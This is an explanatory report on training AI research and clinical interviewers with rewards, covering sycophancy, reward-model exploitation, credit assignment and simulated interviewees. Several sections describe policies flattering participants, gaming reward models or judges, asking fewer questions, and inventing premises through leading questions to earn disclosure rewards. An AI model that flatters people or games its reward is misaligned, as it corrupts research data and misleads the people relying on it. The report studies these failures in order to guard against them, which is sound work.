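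Shapira and colleagues show that strong training can also increase sycophancy when corrections earn more reward on average, because a few agreeable replies with extremely high rewards can come to dominate. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. An interviewer built on a general chatbot would need more than that, since the starting level is already too high.

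The GPT-4o story makes human raters' preference for agreement seem clearer than it is. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined three large collections of human choices and asked whether the agreement was warranted. The share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Preferred replies were often more agreeable where the user was right.

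The exceptions depended on who was rating and how. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, visitors comparing chatbots on a public website still favoured the more agreeable reply, by 23.4 points. Paid annotators in a project on cultural values slightly favoured the less agreeable reply, by 2.3 points. This is encouraging for expert rating because a developer can choose the raters and their instructions.

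Written criteria can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against rubrics that either stressed or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, stressing them led to 2.95 percentage points more wrongful agreement. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the values most likely to produce it. Values drawn at random increased wrongful agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, empathy is a standard item on counselling rubrics, and a judge that can't tell understanding from agreement will reward both.

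### Whether experts resist better than lay raters

No study has trained an interviewer, or any similar model, once on expert ratings and once on lay ratings, then compared how far each group was misled. Wen and colleagues say the effect of raters' ability is an open question, since all their evaluators were competent at the task. Baldo and colleagues show that starting from psychologists' judgements doesn't prevent reward hacking, but they trained their policy against a model of those judgements rather than on ratings from the psychologists themselves.

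General knowledge of sycophancy may not help raters much. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields about an experiment with a chatbot. Of these, 84.7 percent correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82.3 percent expected it to make people's choices more polarised, when it made them less so. Predicting an experiment differs from rating a transcript, but the result is a reason to be wary of experts' intuitions about how agreeable replies affect people.

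Experts in a particular method have a more specific advantage, because they know which faults to look for. Someone trained in Descriptive Experience Sampling will see the praise in reply A at once, while a lay rater may count it in the reply's favour. That advantage shrinks when a reply looks like good use of the method, as a wrong but well-phrased reflection does, because experts are the most likely to admire the phrasing. Model judges seem to have similar trouble. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) found that judges of AI tutors disagreed most when a reply mixed empathy, hedging, partial concession and correction.

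Experts should be less susceptible to direct flattery than ChatGPT users rating replies to their own messages, because the compliments experts read are addressed to somebody else. They may still prefer replies that display their own favourite techniques.

### What flattery does to an interview's data

Flattery changes the answers in an interview, though it may do little harm in ordinary conversation. A respondent whose definition of politics has just been called "quite insightful" may give more answers like it, or hold back a doubt that would spoil the impression. Confirming a participant's interpretation is worse for a method that studies experience, because the researcher can no longer separate what the participant noticed from what the interviewer supplied.

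A larger sample doesn't fix this. If half the public held some view, the interviewer praised everyone who leaned towards it, and one in five of the others claimed to share it, the survey would show 60 percent support. With 81,000 interviews, the margin of sampling error would be about a third of a percentage point, so the result would look very precise but be wrong by ten points. Human interviewers are biased too, but their biases differ, whereas a single trained policy repeats the same bias in every interview.

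Ignoring raters and rewarding whatever gets people to talk may not avoid the problem. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried this with BlenderBot, a public chatbot. They used 3.1 million of its earlier turns to learn which replies tended to get a certain reaction, then generated 20 candidate replies at a time and chose the one most likely to get it. When that reaction was an answer of at least 20 words, people preferred the chatbot to the original by 12 points, but the share of unfriendly replies rose from 9.0 to 12.5 percent.

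Choosing replies to get an answer of any kind raised the share of controversial replies from 17.0 to 24.5 percent, perhaps because people write back when provoked. Choosing replies to get joyful answers halved the share from 17.0 to 8.5 percent. But an interviewer that aims for joyful answers would avoid painful subjects, and one that aims for long answers might provoke people to get them.

### Comparing the remedies

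Early stopping is the simplest defence against an exploited reward model. Experts rate fresh replies at intervals during training, and the developer keeps the version they rated best, whatever happened to the reward afterwards. In the counselling experiment, stopping the reward-only run at its best point would have closed 0.32 of the 0.43-point gap between the two final models. Dynalize's best score was still 0.23 points higher than the reward-only run's best, so stopping early gives up some possible improvement.

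Finding the right moment also takes many ratings. With 100 rated replies from each of two versions, and scores as spread out as in the anchor example, a decline of 0.3 points would be barely detectable. Blind side-by-side comparisons may reveal a decline sooner.

A stronger KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like early stopping. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Some policies can then earn arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested didn't seem to make such errors.

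The penalty also depends only on how far the policy has moved, not on whether the move was good. Suppose the share of replies that open with "Okay" rises from 1 to 60 percent and nothing else changes. The KL divergence is about 2.1, so a penalty weight of 0.02 reduces the reward by only 0.04. A weight large enough to prevent this change would also discourage reply B.

With a reward-model ensemble, the developer trains several reward models and combines their scores, for example by using the lowest. If three models give a strange reply 1.2, 1.1 and 0.3, the reply earns 0.3. Combining scores works when the models make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human preference data, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it in several real cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) had several language models judge answers to maths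 problems. The combined reward was steadier than a single judge's, but late in training it still rose while accuracy fell. Ensembles also need more computing resources, though *UMM-RM* (2025) describes less demanding versions in which the models share most of their parameters.

Dynalize penalises particular habits and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged, which is its advantage over a KL penalty. It needs a judge to check every reply, and it can penalise a habit only after the habit has appeared in several. It also depends on a language model to identify the fault, so if the model classes "So you were picturing his face" as good listening, it will write no penalty for it.

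If the experts themselves prefer the wrong replies, none of these remedies corrects the preference. Early stopping keeps the version that pleases them most, and every model in an ensemble learns from the same ratings. The developer has to ask the experts different questions. The experts could record praise, leading questions and unsupported restatements separately from their overall score, and quote the participant's words that support each restatement. The rating set could also include pairs of replies that are identical except for a compliment, so that the developer can detect any bias towards compliments before training amplifies it.

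## Can a rated reply stand for the whole interview?

A reply with no flattery or other fault can still be the wrong choice, and the expert who rates it can't see what the participant would have said to a different question. One of the psychiatrists remarked that two raters may imagine different people receiving the same reply. They may also imagine different conversations following it.

Suppose a researcher wants to know why nurses leave hospital jobs. A former nurse tells the AI interviewer, "The hours were bad, and then there was the thing with my manager." The interviewer could reply, "It sounds as if the hours wore you down. What did a typical week look like?" An expert gives this 5 out of 5 because the interviewer shows it was listening and asks one open question. The interviewer could instead ask, "What happened with your manager?" The expert gives this a 3 because it is blunt about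 a sensitive matter so early in the interview.

After the question about hours, the nurse describes her shifts at length and never mentions the manager again. After the question about the manager, she says, "Oh, nothing much," and the conversation moves to her training. Ten turns later, she explains that her manager cut her shifts after she reported a medication error. She may have taken the blunt question as a sign that the subject was welcome, but the question looked like a failure until she returned to it.

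Working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a result is called *credit assignment*. A common method in reinforcement learning gives each turn its own reward plus a shrinking share of the rewards that follow:

credit for a turn = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the turn, r₁ is the reward one turn later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the nurse's disclosure is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the question just before it gets a credit of 1 and the question about the manager, ten turns earlier, gets 0.35. Setting γ to 1 gives both full credit, but also gives full credit to every pointless question in between. Training with one reward per conversation, as in ResidencyRL, has the same problem. If one question out of 20 made an interview succeed, the update makes all 20 more likely. The other 19 lose that advantage only if they also appear in interviews that go badly.

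### Four things to reward

A developer could base the reward on each reply, the whole transcript, what the participant disclosed, or a later result outside the conversation. The table applies each option to the nurse's two possible interviews.

| What earns the reward | Which interview scores higher | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each reply | The one about hours, at the first choice | The rater can't see what comes later |
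| The whole transcript | Probably the one about the manager, if the expert notices the dropped topic in the other | One score covers many replies |
| What the participant disclosed | The one about the manager | Someone has to decide which disclosures are useful |
| A later result, such as fewer nurses leaving | Unknown | The result takes months and has many other causes |

A *process reward* is a reward for individual steps, and an *outcome reward* is a reward for the end result. A process reward gives the policy more frequent guidance, but it depends on someone's opinion of what makes a good step. With an outcome reward, the policy can learn any method that achieves the result, including methods that no expert would accept.

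### Rewards for every turn and for the diagnosis

Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor-R1*, used both kinds of reward to train a medical interviewer. The policy, a model with eight billion parameters, talked to simulated patients for up to ten turns. A model judge scored each turn from −5 to 5 on eight qualities, including safety, medical accuracy, information gathering and empathy. At the end, a correct diagnosis earned 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The reward for a turn was

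turn reward = weighted sum of the eight scores / (5 × sum of the weights)

Safety, reasoning and accuracy each had a weight of 1, information gathering 0.8, and empathy and humility 0.5 each. Any negative score for safety overrode this formula and set the turn's reward to −1, and a negative score for reasoning or accuracy set it to −0.75, so a high empathy score couldn't make up for dangerous advice.

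With these weights, a turn that scores 3 on every quality gets a reward of 0.60. Raising its information-gathering score to 5 increases the reward only to 0.65, but lowering its safety score to −1 reduces the reward to −1. The formula therefore discourages unsafe turns much more strongly than it encourages excellent questions.

Lai and colleagues tested the agent on MAQuE, a benchmark of medical questioning with simulated patients. They also trained a version without the turn rewards. The scores below are out of 100.

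| Version | Diagnostic accuracy | Coverage of relevant information | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.0 | 33.5 | 43.2 |
| Trained without turn rewards | 52.0 | 36.1 | 63.2 |
| Trained with both rewards | 60.0 | 38.5 | 93.8 |

The turn rewards raised accuracy by eight points, which is evidence that judging individual steps can improve the final result. But they seem to have changed how the agent spoke more than how much it found out, since they raised empathy by 30.6 points and coverage by only 2.4. GPT-4.1, which had none of this training, scored 46.0 for coverage.

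Removing only the veto raised the share of responses that the judge rated unsafe from 0.8 to 1.8 percent, a difference of about five responses in 500 test cases.

The judge is the weakest part of the design. Lai and colleagues compared its scores with those of two licensed physicians on 40 cases and reported only that the rank correlation was "above 0.24". A correlation of 0.24 is low, though they describe the agreement as moderately high. A turn-by-turn reward relies on this judge up to ten times in every conversation.

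### Credit for reducing uncertainty

A process reward doesn't have to come from a judge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* describes three simulated clinical tasks in which an agent asks about one finding at a time and then chooses an action. The outcome reward was

reward = value of the chosen action − 0.03 × number of questions

The researchers wrote the simulator, so they could calculate the best possible sequence of questions for each task. They then compared this reward with a *dense* one, which also gave credit for every answer that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. Entropy measures that uncertainty:

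entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible condition. Two equally likely conditions have an entropy of 0.69. If an answer makes one of them 90 percent likely, entropy falls to 0.33, a reduction of 0.37 before rounding. A weight λ converts this reduction into reward. With λ at 0.2, the question earns a credit of 0.07, which more than covers its cost of 0.03. A repeated question reduces no uncertainty and earns nothing.

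In one task, the agent had to decide how urgently to treat chest or abdominal pain. The last column below shows how often at least one of 12 attempts at a moderate-risk case came within 0.03 of the ideal reward. The figures for the two trained versions are averages over three training runs.

| Version | Questions per case | Average reward | Moderate-risk cases with a near-ideal attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
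| Before training | 2.5 | 0.251 | 26% |
| Outcome reward only | 1.8 | 0.285 | 38% |
| Outcome reward plus credit for information | 2.1 | 0.313 | 67% |

The ideal sequence averaged 3.8 questions. Training on the outcome alone raised the average reward partly by making the agent ask fewer questions, because a middling action after one question was good enough for most patients. Adding credit for information made the agent's questions more useful but didn't restore their number. The improvement on the 35 moderate-risk cases is clearer than the improvement in average reward, because the average rewards of individual runs overlapped. On high-risk cases, the average reward fell from 0.160 to 0.098 with the outcome reward alone and stayed at 0.157 with the added credit, but the test included only two such patients.

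The right value of λ differed between tasks. In a task about blood-thinner doses, where the ideal was 3.0 questions, the agent asked 1.2 with λ at 0.03, 2.7 with λ at 0.1 and 4.1 with λ at 0.2. The middle setting came closest to the ideal, but its average reward was slightly lower than with the outcome reward alone. Questions could add little value in this task, and the researchers ran each setting only once.

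In the third task, reviewing requests for repeat prescriptions, the agent first learned thorough questioning by imitation and asked 2.8 questions per case. Training on the outcome reward then cut this to 1.3. The average reward rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but the average for high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. Credit for information hardly helped in this task. There were only seven high-risk patients and one training run, but the direction matches the first task. An interviewer built on an expert's method could also become less thorough if the reward favoured short interviews.

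Entropy is also hard to use outside such simulations. It requires a list of the possible hidden conditions and the probability of each, and nobody can write that list for the nurse's reasons for leaving. The researchers point out that even in medicine, a question can reduce uncertainty without changing the treatment.

### Scoring what a research interview brings out

Research interviews have no correct diagnosis, so a developer has to put a value on what participants reveal. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, propose this formula:

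interview value = α × planned subtopics covered + γ × new subtopics covered − β × cost

A planned subtopic is one in the interview guide. A new subtopic is a relevant one that the participant raises and the guide didn't anticipate. (This γ is a weight, unrelated to the γ used earlier for future rewards.) The formula penalises length, as the older rewards for telephone systems did, but the term for new subtopics makes it suitable for exploratory interviews.

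The researchers tested the formula with interviews about how AI is changing people's work, using a guide with 48 subtopics. They set α to 1/48, γ to 1/24 and β to 1/72, with no penalty for the first ten questions. After that, fully covering a planned subtopic offsets the penalty for one and a half questions, and fully covering a new one offsets the penalty for three. If the nurse had needed four extra questions before she explained what happened with her manager, the formula would have counted the discovery as a small loss. Researchers can change the weights, but they have to choose them before they know what participants will reveal.

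SparkMe, Anugraha and colleagues' interviewer, uses the formula to plan its questions, not to train a policy. After every two turns, a language model simulates three ways the conversation could continue, each three turns long, and recommends the most valuable one. This gives a question some credit for what it might lead to, but three turns would not reach the nurse's disclosure.

In interviews with 200 simulated workers, SparkMe averaged a coverage score of 0.977 for planned subtopics, compared with 0.930 for the best of four other interviewers. The researchers then randomly assigned 70 real workers from seven professions to SparkMe or MimiTalk, an earlier AI interviewer. On a five-point scale, participants rated SparkMe higher for coverage (4.37 against 3.14) and depth (4.06 against 3.09), but rated the two about equally for comfort.

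Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research also read 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had conducted them. They rated SparkMe higher for probing (3.85 against 2.70) and for responding to what participants said (4.00 against 2.95), but lower for letting participants control their own accounts (3.75 against 4.20). With so few transcripts, that last difference could be due to chance, but it is the one developers should watch, because an interviewer that pursues new topics hard may start to suggest them.

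The analysis found no new subtopics in the 35 MimiTalk interviews. Very likely, some of the 35 people said something about their work that the guide had missed. But the measure counts a subtopic only if the interview covers it in enough detail, so it would not have counted a passing remark like the nurse's. The zero is better evidence that MimiTalk didn't follow up on such remarks than that nobody made them.

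Anugraha and colleagues suggest that their formula could eventually be used as a training reward in conversations with simulated interviewees. They consider the quality of those simulations the main obstacle.

### Checking simulated interviewees against real ones

Ivey and colleagues tested that obstacle most directly. Each of their simulated participants has a short personal description and 200 written memories. Six of the memories contain findings from a published interview study, and the rest are ordinary background. The participants also differ in six traits, such as how much they know, how much they say and how willing they are to disclose private matters. When the interviewer asks a question, the program retrieves the five most relevant memories and a language model uses them to write an answer. An interviewer therefore has to ask about related topics to bring out the planted findings.

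A report on each interviewer then covers three areas. For participants' responses, it gives the total relevant material, the share of the guide covered, and the number of relevant answers outside the guide. For the interviewer's behaviour, it gives ratings of coherence and adaptation to answers, and counts of leading questions, unclear questions and attempts to build rapport. For participants' experience, it gives estimates of their comfort and overall satisfaction.

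To test whether the simulation predicts real interviews, the researchers ran five AI interviewers on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of generative AI at work. They recruited 30 people for each of the 15 combinations of interviewer and topic, 450 in all, and ran the same combinations with simulated participants. Across 12 measures, the average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.86. The correlation was lowest for comfort (0.60) and overall experience (0.67). Experts who read unlabeled excerpts found the simulated participants as realistic as the real ones, rating them 3.51 and 3.34 respectively on a four-point scale.

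This strongly supports using the simulation to compare finished interviewers, at least on these topics. The researchers finished designing the simulation before comparing it with the human studies, except that they later matched the mix of traits to surveys of the real participants. A developer with a new topic would not have such surveys.

The ranking of interviewers also depended on the test. SparkMe was one of the five, but LLMRoleplay, a simpler system that works through the guide in order, covered more of the guide than any of the others with both real and simulated participants. In Anugraha and colleagues' simulation, LLMRoleplay had covered less than SparkMe. The two tests used different topics, underlying models and time limits, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a developer shouldn't choose an interviewer based on one simulation.

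Training requires more of the simulation than comparing interviewers does. Each correlation compares averages over 30 interviews, but a reward has to reflect whether one question worked better than another with one participant. A simulation could get the averages right and still react wrongly to individual questions. None of the five interviewers had been trained against these simulated participants, so the study can't show whether the correlations would hold for a policy that had learned to exploit the simulation's weaknesses.

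Simulated participants who disliked a sensitive question tended to say so, and the interviewer moved on, but real participants, as described earlier, often hid their discomfort from the interviewer. A policy trained only in simulation could therefore learn to keep probing until someone objects.

### Job interviews and their later results

Job interviews have results outside the conversation that can be measured within weeks. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel describe a field experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice interviewer, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, based on the interview and a standardised test. AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, 18 percent more people starting work and 17 percent more people still employed after 30 days.

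These percentages refer to all applicants, not only those hired. Starts and 30-day employment rose by almost the same proportion, so people who started after an AI interview stayed at about the same rate as those who started after a human one (1.17/1.18, or 99 percent). The experiment therefore shows that AI interviews led to more hires who lasted a month, but not that they picked people who were more likely to stay.

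The experiment tested an interviewer but didn't train one. Using its results as a reward would bring back a severe version of the credit problem, because each interview contains many questions but would produce only one outcome, a month later. That outcome would also depend on the applicant's test score, the recruiter's decision, the pay and the new supervisor.

Offers and retention also measure success mainly from the employer's side. If an applicant withdraws because an honest answer about night shifts shows her that the job would not suit her, the interview has helped her but would receive no reward. An interview with someone who stays for 30 days only because she has no alternative would receive the full reward. An interviewer trained on retention might also learn to ask about childcare or debts, if the answers helped to predict who would stay. The reward would not account for applicants'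 interest in not having to answer such questions.

### Whether outcomes can replace expert ratings

The best argument for outcome rewards is that an interviewer can't earn them with well-phrased questions if, for example, its diagnosis is wrong. A developer who knows the correct diagnosis also doesn't need a panel to agree on it. Outcomes are therefore a valuable check on the expert preferences described in the previous sections, which may reward polish. If experts give high ratings to an interviewer that keeps missing the diagnosis, the developer should doubt those ratings.

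However, the outcomes in these studies also depend on human judgement. Recruiters decided who received a job offer. In the clinical simulations, the researchers chose the value of every action for every condition, and they say that no clinical experts have validated those values. Ivey and colleagues had experts check their automatic measures of interviewer behaviour and guide coverage. Using outcomes means that experts do much of their work earlier, when they define success, and score fewer individual replies.

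For research interviews, that definition is most of the problem. The nurse's account of her manager is valuable in a study of why nurses leave, but a distraction in a study of shift patterns. A model judge can count disclosures, but it can't identify the ones the study needs until someone who knows the method has specified them.

A policy can also exploit simulated interviewees to earn a reward for disclosure. Ivey and colleagues tell simulated participants with poor memories that they will often accept a detail that a question takes for granted. Real people do this too. But a policy rewarded for new and relevant answers could ask, "How did your manager punish you for reporting the error?" before the nurse had mentioned any error. If she accepts the premise, the transcript contains a striking disclosure that came from the interviewer.

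Developers can guard against this by checking for some of the faults that experts look for in single replies. For example, they could reward disclosure over the whole interview but give no credit for an answer to a leading question, much as Doctor-R1's veto overrides the other scores when a turn is unsafe. An expert can recognise a leading question from just the reply and the few turns before it. But to judge whether the interviewer should have asked about the hours or the manager, the expert needs the rest of the transcript, and ideally several simulated continuations of each question.
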